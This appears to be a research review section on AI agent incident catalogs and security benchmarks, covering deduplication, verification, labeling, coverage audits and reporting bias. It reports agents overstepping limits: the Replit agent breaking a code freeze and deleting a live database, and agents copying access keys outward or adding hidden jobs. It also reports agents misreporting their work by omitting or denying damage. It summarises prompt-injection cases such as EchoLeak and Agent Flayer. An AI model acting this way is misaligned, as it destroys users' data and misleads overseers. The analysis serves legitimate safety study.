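### What one record counts

A popular story can appear in dozens of places, so Kumar and colleagues looked for duplicates among the candidates. They flagged candidates that shared an identifier, source or quotation, matched on both vendor and date, or had similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging removed 115 duplicates, almost a fifth of the candidates, and left the 487 records.

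One record can represent an event, a coordinated advisory, a vulnerability or a criminal campaign, so a campaign with thousands of victims counts as much as an accident with one. If criminals exploit a known flaw, their campaign gets a record separate from the flaw's only if it has its own source and raises its own question about harm. These rules make the count consistent, but the share of records in a category does not measure its share of victims or losses.

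The OECD monitor merges events by finding the ten existing summaries closest to a new one and having a language model decide whether any of them describes the same event. The system collects articles for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to become a separate event. A company's investigation often takes longer than that, so the most informative report could appear as a new incident while the original entry stays uncorrected.

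The opposite mistake is to merge separate events because they look alike. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both involve prompt injection that steals data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, so a program comparing summaries could easily confuse them, but they have different CVE numbers and became public a year apart.

### Checking the story

A quotation shows that a source made a claim, but the claim can still be wrong, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Several news stories may rely on the same account. Fortune, for example, based its description of the Replit deletion largely on Jason Lemkin's posts. More coverage of those posts would not add independent evidence.

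Wang and colleagues checked each report against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's investigation or a researcher's disclosure. Of the 253 incidents, they confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76 (30%), usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. Most of the corrections were small. Sources contradicted 2 of the remaining incidents, and 7 stayed unconfirmed.

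One of the two contradicted reports concerned a Swedish television show. Tom's Hardware reported in a headline that an "unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit" weeks before release. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. If a rule had required only a source and a quotation, the headline could have passed, and a benchmark author could have cited it for a scenario in which an agent destroys a company's files. Agents have destroyed files in other cases, but this report would not have been evidence for the scenario.

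Some accounts of well-documented events also contain errors. The AI Incident Database lists a Cyber Express story about the Replit case whose headline says the agent deleted a "codebase", but it deleted a database. A presentation by Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, attributes the deletion to a maintenance task the agent had invented and describes the database as Replit's. The data belonged to SaaStr, which reported that the agent was reacting to empty query results. A scenario based on the presentation would test for a different failure from the one SaaStr reported.

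Sources sometimes disagree about what caused an incident. To choose which incidents to rebuild, Wang and colleagues ranked the evidence from strongest to weakest: a first-party investigation, a vendor's confirmation, a CVE entry or advisory, a researcher's disclosure, a victim's account, and news reports alone. Companies belong near the top because they have the logs, but they also have reputations to protect. For example, press reports attributed an Amazon cloud outage to Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, while Amazon attributed it to "misconfigured access controls". A company's admission that its agent caused harm is strong evidence, since the company has little reason to make that up, but a denial is weaker evidence.

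AI agents also did most of the checking for ROGUE-AI, and a person stepped in when no agent could confirm a source. The main evidence that this worked is the number of errors the agents caught. It shows that they did not simply approve everything, but not how many errors they missed or introduced. Wang and colleagues did have a person review a sample of the labels.

### Separating route, role and harm

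Many incident lists have a single category for what happened. The registry uses separate labels for three things that are easy to confuse.

The *disclosure route* records how the event became public. An event can be an attack or attempted attack observed in the wild, a vulnerability a researcher reported to the vendor, a research demonstration, or a "safety failure", which has no attacker.

The *causal role* records the part the AI played in the incident. In 380 records, the agent acted. In 69, the AI system was the target, for example when someone attacked it to get data. In 36, a person acted on what the AI had produced, and in 2, the source only got a response out of it. This label prevents a person's decision to follow bad advice from being counted as an agent's action. But the boundary is often unclear, and the team marked the role as debatable in 113 records.

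The label *realized harm* requires a real victim. It usually follows from the disclosure route, but not always. In one research demonstration, the researchers' code ran on the computers of 16 people who had not consented, so the registry counts it as realized harm. An attack in the wild can also fail and harm nobody.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, assumed the worst case when a report did not make clear whether harm had occurred. In one report, a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down, and the coders labeled the incident as though the decision had been wrong. This is a reasonable way to study what kinds of harm are possible, but it would not work for counting harm that occurred, because missing information would increase the total.

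One curator made or settled the registry's initial labels. A second person then checked all 487 records with those labels visible. Such a reviewer will catch obvious mistakes, but on a close call can easily accept a label that looks reasonable. Kumar and colleagues recognize this and do not report an agreement score.

They also disclose that their employer sells agent security products. The people who chose and labeled the records therefore worked for a company that could benefit from a catalog that makes agents look dangerous. Some of the team's choices go against that commercial interest, including labeling EchoLeak as a demonstration and repeatedly warning against using the counts to estimate risk. A planned correction process independent of the employer was not yet running when the team froze the data in September 2026.

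### How well labelers agree

Labels for the cause of an incident leave more room for judgment than labels for harm. OWASP, for example, has classified the GitHub MCP attack in two ways. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as an example of a supply chain vulnerability, while OWASP's tracker lists it under five codes, none of which is for supply chain vulnerabilities.

Wang and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement by having two language models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, label each incident independently. Both models received only the same written guide and the incident's record. They labeled the setting, the root cause, the adversary, the harm, whether an agent's decision caused it, and whether reproducing it would require training a model.

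The two models disagreed on at least one label for 134 incidents, more than half of the catalog. A third model, GPT-5.6-luna, then labeled those incidents, and disagreements were decided by majority vote. For 22 labels, all three models gave different answers, so another model pass applied the guide's tie-break rules and one author made the final decision.

The team reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, because the simple percentage can be misleading. If 86% of incidents have no attacker, a labeler who never reads the reports and always answers "no attacker" will be right 86% of the time. Kappa adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance:

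κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the labelers agree. The chance level, p_e, is the agreement to expect if each labeler used each label as often as they did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two models' scores ranged from 0.65, on whether an agent's decision caused the harm, to 0.88 on the type of adversary.

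A further check shows how the calculation works. GPT-5.6-luna labeled the 72 incidents with real-world harm again without seeing the final labels. It matched them on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases, or 92%, but kappa was only 0.68. Wang and colleagues do not give the full breakdown, but only one breakdown fits their figures:

| | New label: attacker | New label: no attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
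| Final label: attacker | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Final label: no attacker | 4 | 58 | 62 |
| Total | 12 | 60 | 72 |

Here p_o = 66/72 = 0.917. The chance level is

p_e = (10 × 12 + 62 × 60) / 72² = 0.741,

so κ = (0.917 − 0.741) / (1 − 0.741) = 0.68. Most of the 92% comes from the fact that attackers are rare in this group.

For root causes, the labels matched in only 55 cases (76%). Kappa was still slightly higher, at 0.70, because with eleven possible causes the labels would match by chance only about a fifth of the time.

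The disagreements about attackers matter to anyone studying the ten attacks, because the new labels left out two of them and added four others. They hardly affect the broader finding that most of these incidents had no attacker, since there are 62 such incidents under the final labels and 60 under the new ones.

This check was not fully independent, because GPT-5.6-luna had also settled disagreements over the original labels. One author read another 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the adversary and root cause labels for all of them. That is reassuring, but even if 5% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no errors about one time in five.

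Labelers can also agree on a wrong label when the record is wrong. If the record had repeated the headline's account of the Swedish deletion, two careful labelers would probably have agreed that an agent caused it.

### EchoLeak and Replit under both schemes

The table shows how the two schemes treat EchoLeak and the Replit deletion. An asterisk marks a label that follows from a team's written definitions but that its paper does not state for that incident.

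| Scheme and label | EchoLeak | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Registry: disclosure route | Reported to the vendor* | Safety failure* |
| Registry: causal role | Agent acted* | Agent acted* |
| Registry: realized harm | No | Yes |
| Registry: autonomy | Assistant | Semi-autonomous |
| ROGUE-AI: kind of evidence | Demonstration on a commercial product | Harm in the wild |
| ROGUE-AI: adversary | Author of content the agent reads* | None |
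| ROGUE-AI: root cause | Untrusted instruction* | Wrong target or instruction disregard* |

All the schemes classify EchoLeak as a demonstration and the Replit deletion as an event that harmed someone, which is the distinction that matters most for a benchmark. The registry's autonomy label depends on what the agent did in the event, not on how the vendor markets the product. Copilot counts as an assistant because it retrieved the email during a conversation the user had started. Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because it issued several commands without approval for each, but within a task the user had given it.

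The cause of the Replit deletion is harder to label. The agent broke a code freeze, which is the ROGUE-AI guide's example of disregarding an instruction. It also deleted live data from a database shared by its development work and the live site, and Wang and colleagues count deleting the wrong database as a wrong target. When two causes fit, their labelers choose the one closest to the agent's decision, but that rule does not clearly settle this case. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use a third category, "rogue agents", which they associate with concealment and self-directed action.

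The choice of label affects what a benchmark would test. A scenario about disregarded instructions would test whether the agent obeys a freeze, while one about a wrong target would test whether it notices that a test database is also the live one. Someone who read only the label "rogue agent" might design a scenario about deception and leave out the shared database.

### Two meanings of "in the wild"

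Both catalogs use the phrase "in the wild", but they define it differently. In the registry, it means an actual attack or attempt that someone observed, whether or not it did any harm. Accidents go in a separate category, safety failures. In Wang and colleagues' ROGUE-AI, it means harm that occurred in practice, whether or not there was an attacker. The Replit deletion was a harmful accident, so it counts as "in the wild" in ROGUE-AI but not in the registry.

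Applying both meanings to the registry's own records shows how much this matters.

| Event in the registry | Records | In the wild, as the registry uses it | In the wild, as ROGUE-AI uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that caused harm | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Attack or attempt without harm | 18 | 18 | – |
| Failure without an attacker that caused harm | 87 | – | 87 |
| Failure without an attacker or harm | 5 | – | – |
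| Total | 202 | 110 | 179 |

The second total leaves out five vulnerability reports and research demonstrations that also harmed someone. The same 202 records contain 110 or 179 events in the wild, depending on which definition is used. The share of events without an attacker changes even more, from zero by definition to 49% (87 of 179).

Under the registry's meaning, ROGUE-AI's count would instead fall, from 72 incidents in the wild to between 10 and 20. Only 10 of the 72 involved an attacker. Those 10 would remain, and some or all of the 10 attack campaigns that Wang and colleagues classify separately as threat reports would be added.

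The definition explains only part of the difference between the catalogs. Even under ROGUE-AI's definition, about half of the registry's incidents in the wild had no attacker, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI. One likely reason is that the registry includes misuse, while Wang and colleagues exclude incidents in which a malicious owner directed the agent to do harm. An author who cites either catalog as evidence that attacks on agents are a real problem should count the attacks separately, since 62 of the 72 incidents in ROGUE-AI had no attacker.

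## Deriving scenarios from incidents and auditing coverage

Researchers with a collection of incidents can write scenarios from it, instead of looking for reports that fit scenarios they already have. They can also use it to check what an existing benchmark leaves out. Scenarios written from incidents have a source from the start, which most of b3's scenarios lack. But a scenario can still differ greatly from its source, and outsiders may not be able to see the source.

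### Choosing which incidents to use

A catalog usually holds more incidents than a team can turn into tests, and a random sample would mostly contain the kinds people report most. Wang and colleagues avoided this by sorting 199 suitable incidents into 38 classes, each combining a setting, such as coding, with a root cause. The largest class, prompt injection against coding agents, had 27 incidents, while 14 had only one. They then used a fixed rule to pick from each class the one or two incidents with the strongest evidence, 56 in total.

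In a random sample of 56, the largest class would have supplied seven or eight incidents instead of at most two. The rule therefore produces a varied set of scenarios, but their proportions can't be used to estimate how often each kind of incident occurs.

### ADR-Bench

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that monitors the AI agents used by Uber employees, and introduces a benchmark called ADR-Bench. ADR-Bench tests whether a monitor notices an attack, whereas AgentDojo and b3 test whether an agent or its model resists one. It has 302 tasks, of which 42 are malicious and 260 are ordinary work. The tasks are fairly long, averaging 28.5 tool calls.

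The team compiled a list of 17 attack techniques, drawing on earlier benchmarks, public incidents and research disclosures, and Uber's internal threat intelligence. It derived the malicious tasks from these techniques. GPT-4 wrote new harmless tasks by varying existing ones.

The paper says the benchmark "reproduces real-world attacks", but its appendix names a public source for only ten of the 17 techniques. Eight of these rest on research by security companies, including Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration. The other two rest on an academic paper about deceptive models and an OWASP description of a risk. The remaining seven techniques, such as impersonating another agent, have no reference, so readers cannot tell whether they come from events at Uber or from the team's own ideas about what an attacker could do.

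Even public sources can make security research sound like a crime. In Agent Flayer, an email automatically creates a ticket in the task tracker Jira, and instructions hidden in the ticket make a coding assistant send out its user's credentials. The Uber team calls this a "campaign" and groups it with industry incidents, but it comes from research by the security company Zenity.

### StepShield

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, January 2026) also tests monitors, but it measures how quickly they react. An alarm counts as early if it comes within three steps of an agent's first harmful action. The benchmark contains 9,429 simulated runs of coding agents, which, according to the paper's introduction, come from "127 real-world security incidents".

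A later section calls the 127 "incident patterns." Their main source is what team members saw while running coding agents at unnamed organizations. In one case, an agent managing model training copied access keys to an outside server. In another, an agent setting up a software pipeline added a hidden recurring job. The team took other patterns from the AI Incident Database, CVE entries and ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of methods for attacking computer systems. An ATT&CK entry describes a method and a CVE entry describes a flaw, so neither has to correspond to an event in which an agent did harm. The paper does not say how many patterns came from each source.

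For each pattern, the team wrote down the agent's task, how the agent departed from it, and the smallest action that counted as a violation. GPT-4o and Claude 3 then generated pairs of runs, one in which the agent does its job and one in which it goes wrong at a step the prompt specifies.

A program chose that step at random, so the moment of failure does not come from the incident. This is a serious limitation for a benchmark about timing. In the team's tests, a monitor built on a language model raised 68% of its alarms early when the violation came near the start of a run, but only 49% when it came near the end. A different distribution of violations would have changed its score. The team also chose the share of harmful runs in the main test set (8.1%) and the balance of the six categories, which are nearly equal in size. StepShield takes little from real events beyond the kind of misbehavior.

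### What private evidence adds

Companies see many failures that never reach a public catalog. They also know how many sessions their agents ran, so they can estimate failure rates, which a public catalog cannot provide. Uber's system covered more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 sessions a day. A scanner for passwords and access keys in prompts found 206 real ones in "hundreds of thousands" of sessions, or roughly one per thousand to few thousand sessions. This is a crude estimate from one company.

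Uber's records also show that ADR-Bench differs considerably from ordinary use. Exposed credentials were the most common real problem, while other kinds of attack were "exceedingly rare". Li and colleagues say the benchmark is not meant to mirror these rates.

Writing scenarios from Uber's own experience did not make the benchmark a good guide to how the monitor would perform there. On the benchmark, the monitor caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. In production, analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false. Another 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security testers had set them off. Some of the false alarms came from deliberate caution about complicated sessions, but zero false alarms in 260 tasks is also compatible with a false alarm rate of about 1%, or around 100 in 10,000 sessions.

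Outsiders can rerun both benchmarks, but they cannot compare the scenarios with the private events behind them. Uber removed or replaced anything that could identify its systems. Felicia and colleagues explain that their logs belong to the companies involved, and that real cases are too rare and lack the matching harmless runs their tests need. These are good reasons to simulate the runs, but readers still have to rely on the team's account of the real events. For example, they cannot check whether the training agent copied the keys on its own or was told to. The team reports good agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.82), but this measures agreement about where the simulated runs go wrong.

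When Wang and colleagues checked records of public incidents, they often had to correct them. StepShield's introduction shows how such errors arise. Citing Fortune, it describes a startup's coding assistant that wiped a production database during a "routine migration task". This is evidently the Replit deletion, which happened during a code freeze, according to SaaStr. Anyone can find this discrepancy because the event is public, but a similar error in one of the private cases would go unnoticed.

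Both teams could have labeled each scenario as based on a public incident, a private incident or a demonstration, or as invented. These labels would have made their evidence easier to judge without revealing anything confidential.

### Auditing a benchmark against a catalog

A coverage audit compares a finished benchmark with a collection of incidents. It has three steps:

1. Choose the fields of the catalog that a test case could share with an incident.
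2. Assign every test case a value in each field, using written rules.
3. List the values, or combinations of values, that have incidents but no test cases.

Kumar and colleagues suggest three fields from the Agent Incident Registry. The *surface* is the kind of system involved, such as a browser agent or a memory store, and has twelve possible values. The *vector* is how the incident began, such as through indirect prompt injection or a malicious component, and falls into eight families. The *trigger* is whether an attacker supplied the input that set off the incident. Realized harm would be a poor field for an audit because simulated scenarios cause no real harm.

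They tried the procedure on InjecAgent's 1,054 cases. Each user tool appears with all 62 attacker instructions, so dividing the number of cases on a surface by 62 gives the number of user tools on it.

| Surface | User tools | Cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise assistant | 7 | 434 | 41.2% |
| Browser agent | 7 | 434 | 41.2% |
| Coding agent | 3 | 186 | 17.6% |
| The other nine surfaces | 0 | 0 | 0% |

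InjecAgent therefore covers three of the twelve surfaces. All of its cases also involve an attacker who plants an instruction in a tool's output, but the registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which harmed someone.

The figure of 92 overstates the gap for a benchmark of language-model agents because the registry also includes physical machines. The breakdown below is based on the registry's published totals.

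| Failures without an attacker | Records | Harmed someone |
|---|---|---|
| An agent built on generative AI acted | 38 | 34 |
| A physical machine without generative AI acted | 44 | 43 |
| The system did not act itself, for example because a person acted on its output | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 87 |

InjecAgent could not reasonably include the 44 failures of physical machines, so the fair comparison is between 38 failures in the registry and none in the benchmark, which is still a clear gap. Kumar and colleagues say that filling it would take tests that contain no text from an attacker and vary the workload, the system's state, the agent's permissions and how it recovers from errors.

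An empty cell is stronger evidence of a gap than a filled cell is of coverage. InjecAgent clearly has nothing like the Replit deletion, which involved a coding agent and no attacker. EchoLeak used indirect prompt injection against an enterprise assistant, so it falls in a cell that InjecAgent covers. But InjecAgent's cases may all differ from EchoLeak in how the data gets out or what the agent is allowed to do without approval. Whether a particular case matches an incident has to be judged separately, using the criteria for a good match.

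### How the mapping changes the result

Kumar and colleagues count three surfaces for InjecAgent by asking which deployed product each user tool resembles. InjecAgent's test program is a generic agent that does not represent any particular product, and they say that, taken literally, it belongs on a single surface, "agent framework". Classifying by product is sensible, because a user would care more about the product than about the test program, but it triples the coverage.

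The audit of 1,054 cases also rests on only 17 decisions about which surface each tool belongs to. The audit must have put the health app with the dentist reviews under enterprise assistants, browser agents or coding agents, although "consumer chatbot" seems at least as natural. Moving the app to that surface would move 62 cases and raise the coverage to four surfaces.

The finding about attackers is much more robust, because every case contains an attacker's instruction no matter how an auditor sorts the tools. An audit is more useful when the auditor says which findings would hold under a different mapping.

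Benchmark developers can also guarantee good coverage by choosing the categories used to measure it. Li and colleagues wrote ADR-Bench's malicious tasks from a list of 17 techniques, then used the same list to compare it with eight other benchmarks. ADR-Bench covered all 17 techniques, while the others each covered three to six. The comparison shows that ADR-Bench includes attacks that AgentDojo lacks, but it cannot reveal attacks missing from both.

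### Auditing against the research literature

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) audited benchmarks against published research instead of incidents. The team, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a language model to extract descriptions of attacks from 932 papers on language-model security. The team then merged different names for the same attack and sorted the results into a taxonomy of 507 types. The papers contained examples of 401 of these, and the team added the other 106, such as instructions hidden in a calendar invitation, from the wider security literature and its own reasoning.

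It then arranged the types in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's goals: harmful output, control of a system or its tools, private information, or disruption of the service. The six columns are the kinds of defense the attack gets around. InjecAgent, AgentDojo and HarmBench (a test of whether models produce harmful text) together cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells and HarmBench shares none with either, although the paper describes all three as having no cells in common.

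Coverage is much higher if one counts types of attack instead of cells, since the six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 types, or about 80%. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, 25% of cells, on the grounds that a cell may contain few types only because researchers have neglected it. That is a fair objection to the 80%, but the 25% treats every cell as equally important, which is no better justified. Neither figure measures what share of the attacks that actually occur fall in the covered cells.

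Such a grid can omit known attacks. The taxonomy by Iyer and colleagues has no entry for attacks that steal information through indirect injection, although EchoLeak and the GitHub attack both belong there, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test for this type. Iyer and colleagues attribute the gap to the papers they collected. Their sorting rules may also have contributed, since an attack that makes a model take an action is classified as "control of a system".

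The row for disruption of service also contains no benchmarks. Researchers have shown that such attacks are possible, and one attack made models use up to 46 times as many tokens (units of text) for their reasoning. But the team checked only six benchmarks and did not include b3, which came out seven months earlier and has a denial-of-service scenario.

The table shows the results of applying the different schemes to InjecAgent. The third row is calculated from the registry's twelve surfaces and eight vectors, and the fourth uses the b3 team's count of one vector and two objectives.

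| Scheme | InjecAgent covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registry: surfaces, by the product each tool resembles | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Registry: surfaces, by the test program itself | 1 of 12 | 8% |
| Registry: surfaces combined with vectors | 3 of 96 | 3% |
| b3: vectors combined with objectives | 2 of 12 | 17% |
| Iyer and colleagues: targets combined with defenses | 2 of 24 | 8% |

Each row applies a different scheme to the same benchmark, so a coverage percentage means little without its scheme, and the list of missing threats is more useful. The 3% in the third row understates the benchmark's coverage because some of the 96 combinations, such as a physical environment acting on a memory store, hardly make sense.

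An audit against research measures how well a benchmark covers what researchers study. A collection of papers about attacks would not include the Replit deletion, which was an accident, so the audit could never show that a benchmark lacks accidents. Auditing against incidents also leaves gaps, since some incidents are never reported.

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues reached a similar view of agent research in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), which separates threats that researchers have described from those they have tested. In 22 studies that released code or data, researchers mostly tested attacks through prompts, memory and tools, usually against single agents. They paid less attention to attacks that unfold over a long time or involve several agents. Baek and colleagues warn that these gaps describe the studies they selected, and that ten of the eleven benchmarks they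 examined came from the same body of work.

### Whether failures without an attacker belong

Leaving accidents out of a security benchmark is arguably not a gap in its coverage. Bazinska and colleagues exclude accidents from their definition of security, and their definition of a vulnerability requires an attacker who controls part of what the model reads. On this view, the Replit deletion is outside b3's scope, and leaving it out is not a flaw.

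There are practical reasons to separate attacks from accidents. An attacker studies the defenses and adapts to them, but a source of accidents, such as a shared database, does not. The two also need different defenses, since a filter for malicious instructions can't prevent an accident that involves none. A single average score could also hide whether a model resists attackers but deletes files carelessly, or the reverse.

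However, people who work in security do deal with accidents. The most common real problem that Uber's security system found was inadvertently shared credentials. OWASP's list of agent risks includes tool misuse, which in the registry's version covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its permissions. Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks identify the source incident for each test case. They also recommend adding hazards without an attacker, because most of the harm in their catalog involved none. But their advice is for "agent safety benchmarks", so it does not directly contradict a narrower definition of security.

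The objection is a good defense of what b3 contains. A team may test only attacks, and will probably test them better for it. But everything the team says about the benchmark then has to fit that narrower scope. The claim that b3 covers the relevant risks exhaustively is too broad, because an agent that deletes a company's data by mistake is surely a relevant risk. And if failures without an attacker are out of scope, the team cannot use the Gemini chatbot's abusive message to support b3.

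The documentation for Inspect Evals' *AgentThreatBench* states the benchmark's scope clearly, though readers could easily miss it. The benchmark has three tasks with 24 samples in total. The documentation says that they cover two of OWASP's ten categories, and it names the other eight. But the summary at the top of the page says that the benchmark evaluates agents "against the OWASP Top 10", and someone who read only the summary would expect far more than two categories.

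For a benchmark like b3, it would be enough to add a sentence beside the score explaining that the benchmark measures how well a model resists planted or malicious instructions, and does not test whether an agent causes harm during ordinary work. A company choosing a model to manage its databases would then know that it needs another test.

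## How reporting shapes the record

A coverage audit against an incident catalog can show that a benchmark has no test for a kind of failure that has occurred, but not how common that failure is, because the catalog holds only events that somebody noticed, made public and entered. If some kinds of event are more likely to reach the catalog than others, its proportions will be wrong even if the curators check every record carefully.

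### Six filters between an event and the record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system and keep a record of it. The record then has to reach a person who will disclose it, a database has to capture the report, and the event has to fit the database's scope. For each filter, the table gives an example of an event that passes and one that does not. An asterisk marks a hypothetical event.

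| Filter | Passes | Does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Jason Lemkin notices that Replit's agent has deleted a live database | Copilot leaks a file through an image address, and the employee sees nothing odd* |
| Attribution | Replit's chief executive confirms that the agent did it | An agent logged in as an employee deletes a shared folder, and the employee gets the blame* |
| Recording | Lemkin's chat preserves the agent's account of the deletion | An agent runs out of steps before it can report what it deleted* |
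| Disclosure | Aim Security publishes EchoLeak | An agent at an unnamed organization copies access keys to an outside server, and the public sees only an anonymous summary in StepShield |
| Capture | Five news reports about Replit reach the AI Incident Database | OWASP's tracker lacks the theft from the trading agent AIXBT until a contributor proposes it |
| Scope | The Agent Incident Registry admits EchoLeak as a demonstration | ROGUE-AI leaves out agents whose malicious owners direct them to do harm |

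Whether an incident is detected and recorded often depends on what the agent tells its user. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes 739 trials in which an agent damaged a database. In 123 of them the agent never gave a final report, nearly always because it had used up its turns. An automatic check flagged another 49 reports for omitting or denying the damage, but the researchers read them and found that 23 were accurate. Together, the 123 missing reports and the 26 inaccurate ones leave 149 trials, or one in five, without a usable account. In a real company, someone would probably notice the missing data eventually, but by then might not connect it to the agent.

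Attribution can also fail in the other direction, as it did when the press blamed an agent for the Swedish television show's lost edit.

Companies rarely disclose incidents themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%). The number is low partly because securities filings only have to cover what matters to investors. But even when *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) looked for any official response from a developer or deployer, it found one for just 5.8% of the incidents added since the AI Incident Database began tracking responses in 2023. Both figures cover only incidents that were already public, so they don't show how many stayed secret.

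Employees may not be free to speak either. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected posts on X about AI systems that appeared to scheme, notes that confidentiality can prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts. Lemkin could post freely because he was working on his own project.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database depends on a few regular contributors to capture incidents, and they mostly submit ones they happen to read about.

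The effects of these filters multiply. Suppose one kind of event has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters and another has a 50% chance. The first has a 26% chance of reaching the database (0.8⁶) and the second has a 1.6% chance (0.5⁶), so the first is about 17 times as likely to be recorded.

An accident inside a company has to pass all six filters, but a demonstration by researchers mostly avoids the first four. The researchers cause the event themselves, so they know that it happened and why, they keep a record, and they usually want to publish it.

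### How selection changes the proportions

The effect on a catalog's proportions follows from a simple formula:

reported share of type i = Nᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ Nⱼpⱼ.

Here Nᵢ is the true number of events of type i, and pᵢ is the chance that one of them reaches the record. The sum in the denominator runs over all types. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | True number | Chance of a report | Reports | Share of reports | True share |
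|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures without an attacker | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 40% | 91% |
| Attacks | 100 | 30% | 30 | 60% | 9% |

Failures were ten times as common as attacks, but attacks were 15 times as likely to be reported, so the 50 reports contain 1.5 attacks for every failure. Someone who saw only those reports would conclude that most events were attacks.

Only the ratio between the two reporting chances affects the shares. If both chances were half as large, the record would contain 10 failures and 15 attacks, and attacks would still make up 60%. A catalog that misses almost every incident can therefore have more accurate proportions than a much more complete one, if its reporting chances for failures and attacks are closer to equal.

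Dividing each count by the chance that such an event gets reported would correct the distortion, but nobody knows those chances for agent incidents, and the result depends heavily on the guess. If 1% of failures were reported instead of 2%, the same 20 reports would imply 2,000 failures, and attacks would make up 5% of events. If 10% were reported, the reports would imply 200 failures, and attacks would make up a third of events.

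*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests a more cautious approach from the economist Charles Manski, in which the analyst calculates the lowest and highest values that the missing events would allow. In the example, 1,050 of the 1,100 events went unreported. Attacks would make up 2.7% of the total if none of those were attacks, and 98.2% if all of them were. Without some assumption about the missing events, the reports barely narrow the range of possible answers.

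It can be more useful to ask how strong the reporting bias would have to be to reverse a finding. ROGUE-AI has 62 harmful failures, which involved no attacker, and 10 harmful attacks. Attacks could be more common in reality only if failures were more than 6.2 times as likely to reach the catalog. That is a large difference, but an advantage of about 36% at each of the six filters would produce it. The bias could well favor failures, since a deleted database is hard to miss and a data thief tries to stay hidden. The registry's counts are much closer, at 92 harmful attacks and 87 harmful failures, so their order would reverse if attacks were about 6% more likely to be reported.

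### Testing the registry's dependence on its sources

Kumar and colleagues examined how much the registry's results depend on where its records came from. The share of records that involve realized harm varies widely with how the incident was disclosed.

| How the event became public | Records | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
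| Vulnerability reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The last two routes supply 285 records but only 5 cases of harm. If researchers had produced twice as many of these records, 570 with 10 cases of harm, the overall share of records with harm would be 189 of 772, or about 24%. If the team had left these records out, the share would be 179 of 202, or 89%. Attacks and accidents would have done the same harm in both cases. The 38% therefore describes the makeup of the collection, as Kumar and colleagues emphasize, and does not measure the risk of using an agent.

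Individual sources also have a large effect on the share of records that involve realized harm. The team's main analysis covers the 336 records in which an agent built on generative AI acted, and 81 of these (24%) involved realized harm. The largest source is embracethered.com, Johann Rehberger's blog. Removing its 75 records, none of which involved realized harm, raises the share to 31%. The ten largest sources account for 170 records, just over half, and removing all of them raises the share to 40%. The catalog is no more representative without Rehberger's work than with it, so these higher figures are not corrections.

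A standard 95% interval for the 24% runs from 20% to 29%, but it understates the uncertainty because it treats every record as independent. Kumar and colleagues also calculated an interval by repeatedly resampling whole websites, keeping each site's records together, and it runs from 15% to 38%. This wider interval still reflects only the variation among sources that the team found, so it can't account for events that never became public.

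b3 also cites Rehberger's blog heavily, so any apparent agreement between b3 and the registry about which attacks matter may come partly from one researcher's choice of targets.

### Why harm seems to rise with autonomy

In the registry's main analysis, 8% of the records about assistants involve realized harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. The breakdown below, calculated from the registry's published counts, suggests an explanation for this difference other than autonomy making agents dangerous. "Field events" are attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, as well as failures without an attacker. "Research reports" are vulnerability reports and demonstrations.

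| Autonomy | Records | Field events | Harm in all records | Harm in field events | Harm in research reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Acts only with approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 24% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 54% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

The share of records that involve harm closely follows the share that describe field events. Most records about assistants describe research, which seldom harms anyone, while most records about fully autonomous agents describe things that went wrong in use. Among field events, harm is common at every level of autonomy and doesn't rise steadily with it.

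Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment for the full catalog by calculating what the share would be if every level of autonomy had the catalog's overall mix of disclosure routes. The adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from the least autonomous level to the most. The pattern largely disappears, although some of the figures are based on only one or two records.

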